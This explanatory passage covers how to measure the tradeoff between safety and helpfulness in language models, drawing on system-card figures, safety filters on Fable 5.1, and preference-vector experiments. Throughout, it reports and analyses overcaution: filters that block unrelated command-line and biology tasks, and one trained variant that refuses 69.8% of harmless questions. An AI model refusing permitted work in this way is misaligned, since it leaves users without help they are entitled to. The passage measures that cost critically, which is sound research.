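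The change from Opus 4 to Opus 4.1 resembles the invented example. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* reports that the harmless response rate rose from 97.27% to 98.76%, so harmful responses fell by more than half. Over-refusal went from 0.05% to 0.08%, a difference within the margin of error.

Comparing figures from different system cards is risky. Opus 4.1 has an over-refusal rate of 0.08% in its own card, but the commentary on the Opus 4.5 card gives 0.13% for the same model. Anthropic regularly updates its tests, and a difference this large can exceed the effect being measured.

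### The cost of filters around the model

Some of the helpfulness lost to safety has nothing to do with preference fine-tuning. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, but Fable 5.1 runs with stricter filters. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) points out that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, and attributes the gap to cybersecurity safeguards that interfered with tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

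How much safety filters appear to reduce helpfulness depends on how testers count blocked tasks. When a filter stopped Fable 5, an older model, Opus 4.8, could answer instead. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, this happened on roughly 8% of the tasks in one general index. The testing company Vals AI published two sets of scores for Fable 5, one that included the older model's answers and one that counted every refusal as a failure. Suppose that filters block 8% of tasks, that Fable 5 would solve 80% of both blocked and unblocked tasks without them, and that the older model solves 60% of the blocked ones. The filters then lower the score from 80% to 78.4% if the older model's answers count, or to 73.6% if they don't.

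Filters can also be stricter than necessary. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, while still barring dual-use work such as virology. If misuse did not become easier, most of the earlier blocks did not make the model safer.

### Grading the harm and the safe replies

A yes/no count of failures gives the same weight to a careless detail and to full instructions for a weapon. Most of the safety gap between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 without a system prompt came from requests about illegal drugs. In one case, Fable 5.1 declined to give an injection dose but described how to make injecting safer. Anthropic grades conservatively and counted many such responses as failures, even when they discouraged drug use. Someone who values harm reduction might count some of them as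 successes, which would narrow the gap. Reporting severe failures separately, as OpenAI does, makes a change in the total easier to interpret.

Evaluations should also grade helpfulness on risky requests, because a general win rate can't show whether refusals have become more useful. Yuan and colleagues did this for OpenAI's safe-completion training by scoring the helpfulness of safe responses only. But a safer model has more responses to score, and the extra ones may be on the hardest requests. Suppose two models both give safe responses worth 4 out of 5 on 90 easy requests. On 10 hard requests, one model gives unsafe responses and the other gives safe responses worth 2. The safer model averages 3.8 and the other averages 4, although the safer model is no worse on any request. Comparing the models only on the 90 requests that both handled safely avoids this error. The remaining 10 show how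 the safer model responds where the other fails.

### Comparing methods across several settings

A single model shows only the result of one training run, which may not be the best its method can do. The simplest way to measure the tradeoff is to train several models with different weights on the safety loss and plot safety against helpfulness, which gives a curve for the method. If one method's curve lies above another's throughout, its advantage doesn't depend on the choice of weight. Jiang and colleagues made a similar comparison by varying how strongly the safety score affected the reward. Their severity-graded reward model gave a better curve than the competing reward models, though they tested this with only one set of rules, written for an Arab publisher.

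Liang, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*, found a cheaper way to vary the balance. For each goal, they trained one model with DPO on ordinary preference pairs and another on the same pairs with the labels swapped. Subtracting the second model's parameters from the first's gives a preference vector $\phi$, which they add to the starting model:

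$$\theta = \theta_{\text{base}} + \eta_{\text{help}}\,\phi_{\text{help}} + \eta_{\text{harmless}}\,\phi_{\text{harmless}}$$

Changing the two coefficients $\eta$ changes the balance without retraining. The researchers tried five values for each and found that the scores changed smoothly.

The table compares the method, with both coefficients set to 1, against two reinforcement learning methods and two versions of DPO. It shows GPT-4o's scores for Llama 3.1 8B, how often the model refused harmless factual questions, and the training time on eight GPUs.

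| Method | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Refusals of harmless questions | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward Soup (reinforcement learning) | 5.81 | 8.60 | 18.9% | 31 hours |
| Safe-RLHF (reinforcement learning) | 5.94 | 8.44 | 21.2% | 19 hours |
| Preference vectors | 6.09 | 8.04 | 10.1% | 4 hours |
| DPO with safety first | 5.60 | 6.53 | 6.7% | 1 hour |
| BFPO (a version of DPO) | 5.42 | 5.94 | 6.5% | 1 hour |

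Preference vectors led to about half as many refusals as reinforcement learning, but the two DPO methods led to even fewer. Reward Soup, Safe-RLHF and preference vectors all beat both DPO methods outright if only the helpfulness and harmlessness scores count, but no method beats any other outright if refusals count as a third score.

Leaving refusal rates out of the measurement can hide a serious failure. Liang and colleagues also built preference vectors from models trained with reinforcement learning instead of DPO. On Llama 3.1 8B, a reward model scored this version higher on both helpfulness (2.47 against 2.00) and harmlessness (5.93 against 3.25), yet it refused 69.8% of the harmless questions, up from 10.1%. The questions come from TruthfulQA and invite common misconceptions, so some of the refusals may be honest admissions of not knowing, but that can hardly account for the increase.

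A fair comparison should also control for how much training each method gets and how far the model moves from its starting point. The reinforcement learning methods trained for roughly five to eight times as long as preference vectors. Another of the team's experiments tested whether the models with swapped labels were needed. Using only the ordinary models lowered the helpfulness score from 2.00 to 1.45 and the harmlessness score from 3.25 to 1.27. But the parameter changes from ordinary and swapped labels point in largely opposite directions, with a cosine of about −0.7, so subtracting one from the other gives a longer vector. If both changes are equally long, this vector moves the model about 1.8 times as far as the ordinary change alone, and some of the improvement may come from that extra distance. Comparing both versions at the same KL divergence from the starting model would show how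 much.

### Checking the result with several evaluators

The choice of evaluator can determine which models are on the frontier. Liang and colleagues evaluated responses with a reward model, GPT-4o, people, and Perspective API, a Google tool that detects toxic language. For Llama 3.1 8B, the reward model and GPT-4o both rated the two reinforcement learning methods as the most harmless, while Perspective API rated their responses as the most harmful of the five. These results may not contradict each other, because a polite response can contain dangerous instructions and a refusal can quote offensive words.

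The disagreement between GPT-4o and people is harder to dismiss. GPT-4o scored Reward Soup above BFPO on both helpfulness and harmlessness for all three models in the study, which would put BFPO below the frontier. People also found Reward Soup more harmless, with a win rate of 59% against 34%, but they found BFPO more helpful, by 52% to 38%. By their ratings, choosing either method means giving up some helpfulness or some harmlessness. The human test was small, with ten sets of ten questions and only a few participants per question. But its result fits with other studies, where users disliked refusals more than judges did, since Reward Soup refused harmless questions almost three times as often as BFPO on Llama 3.1 8B.
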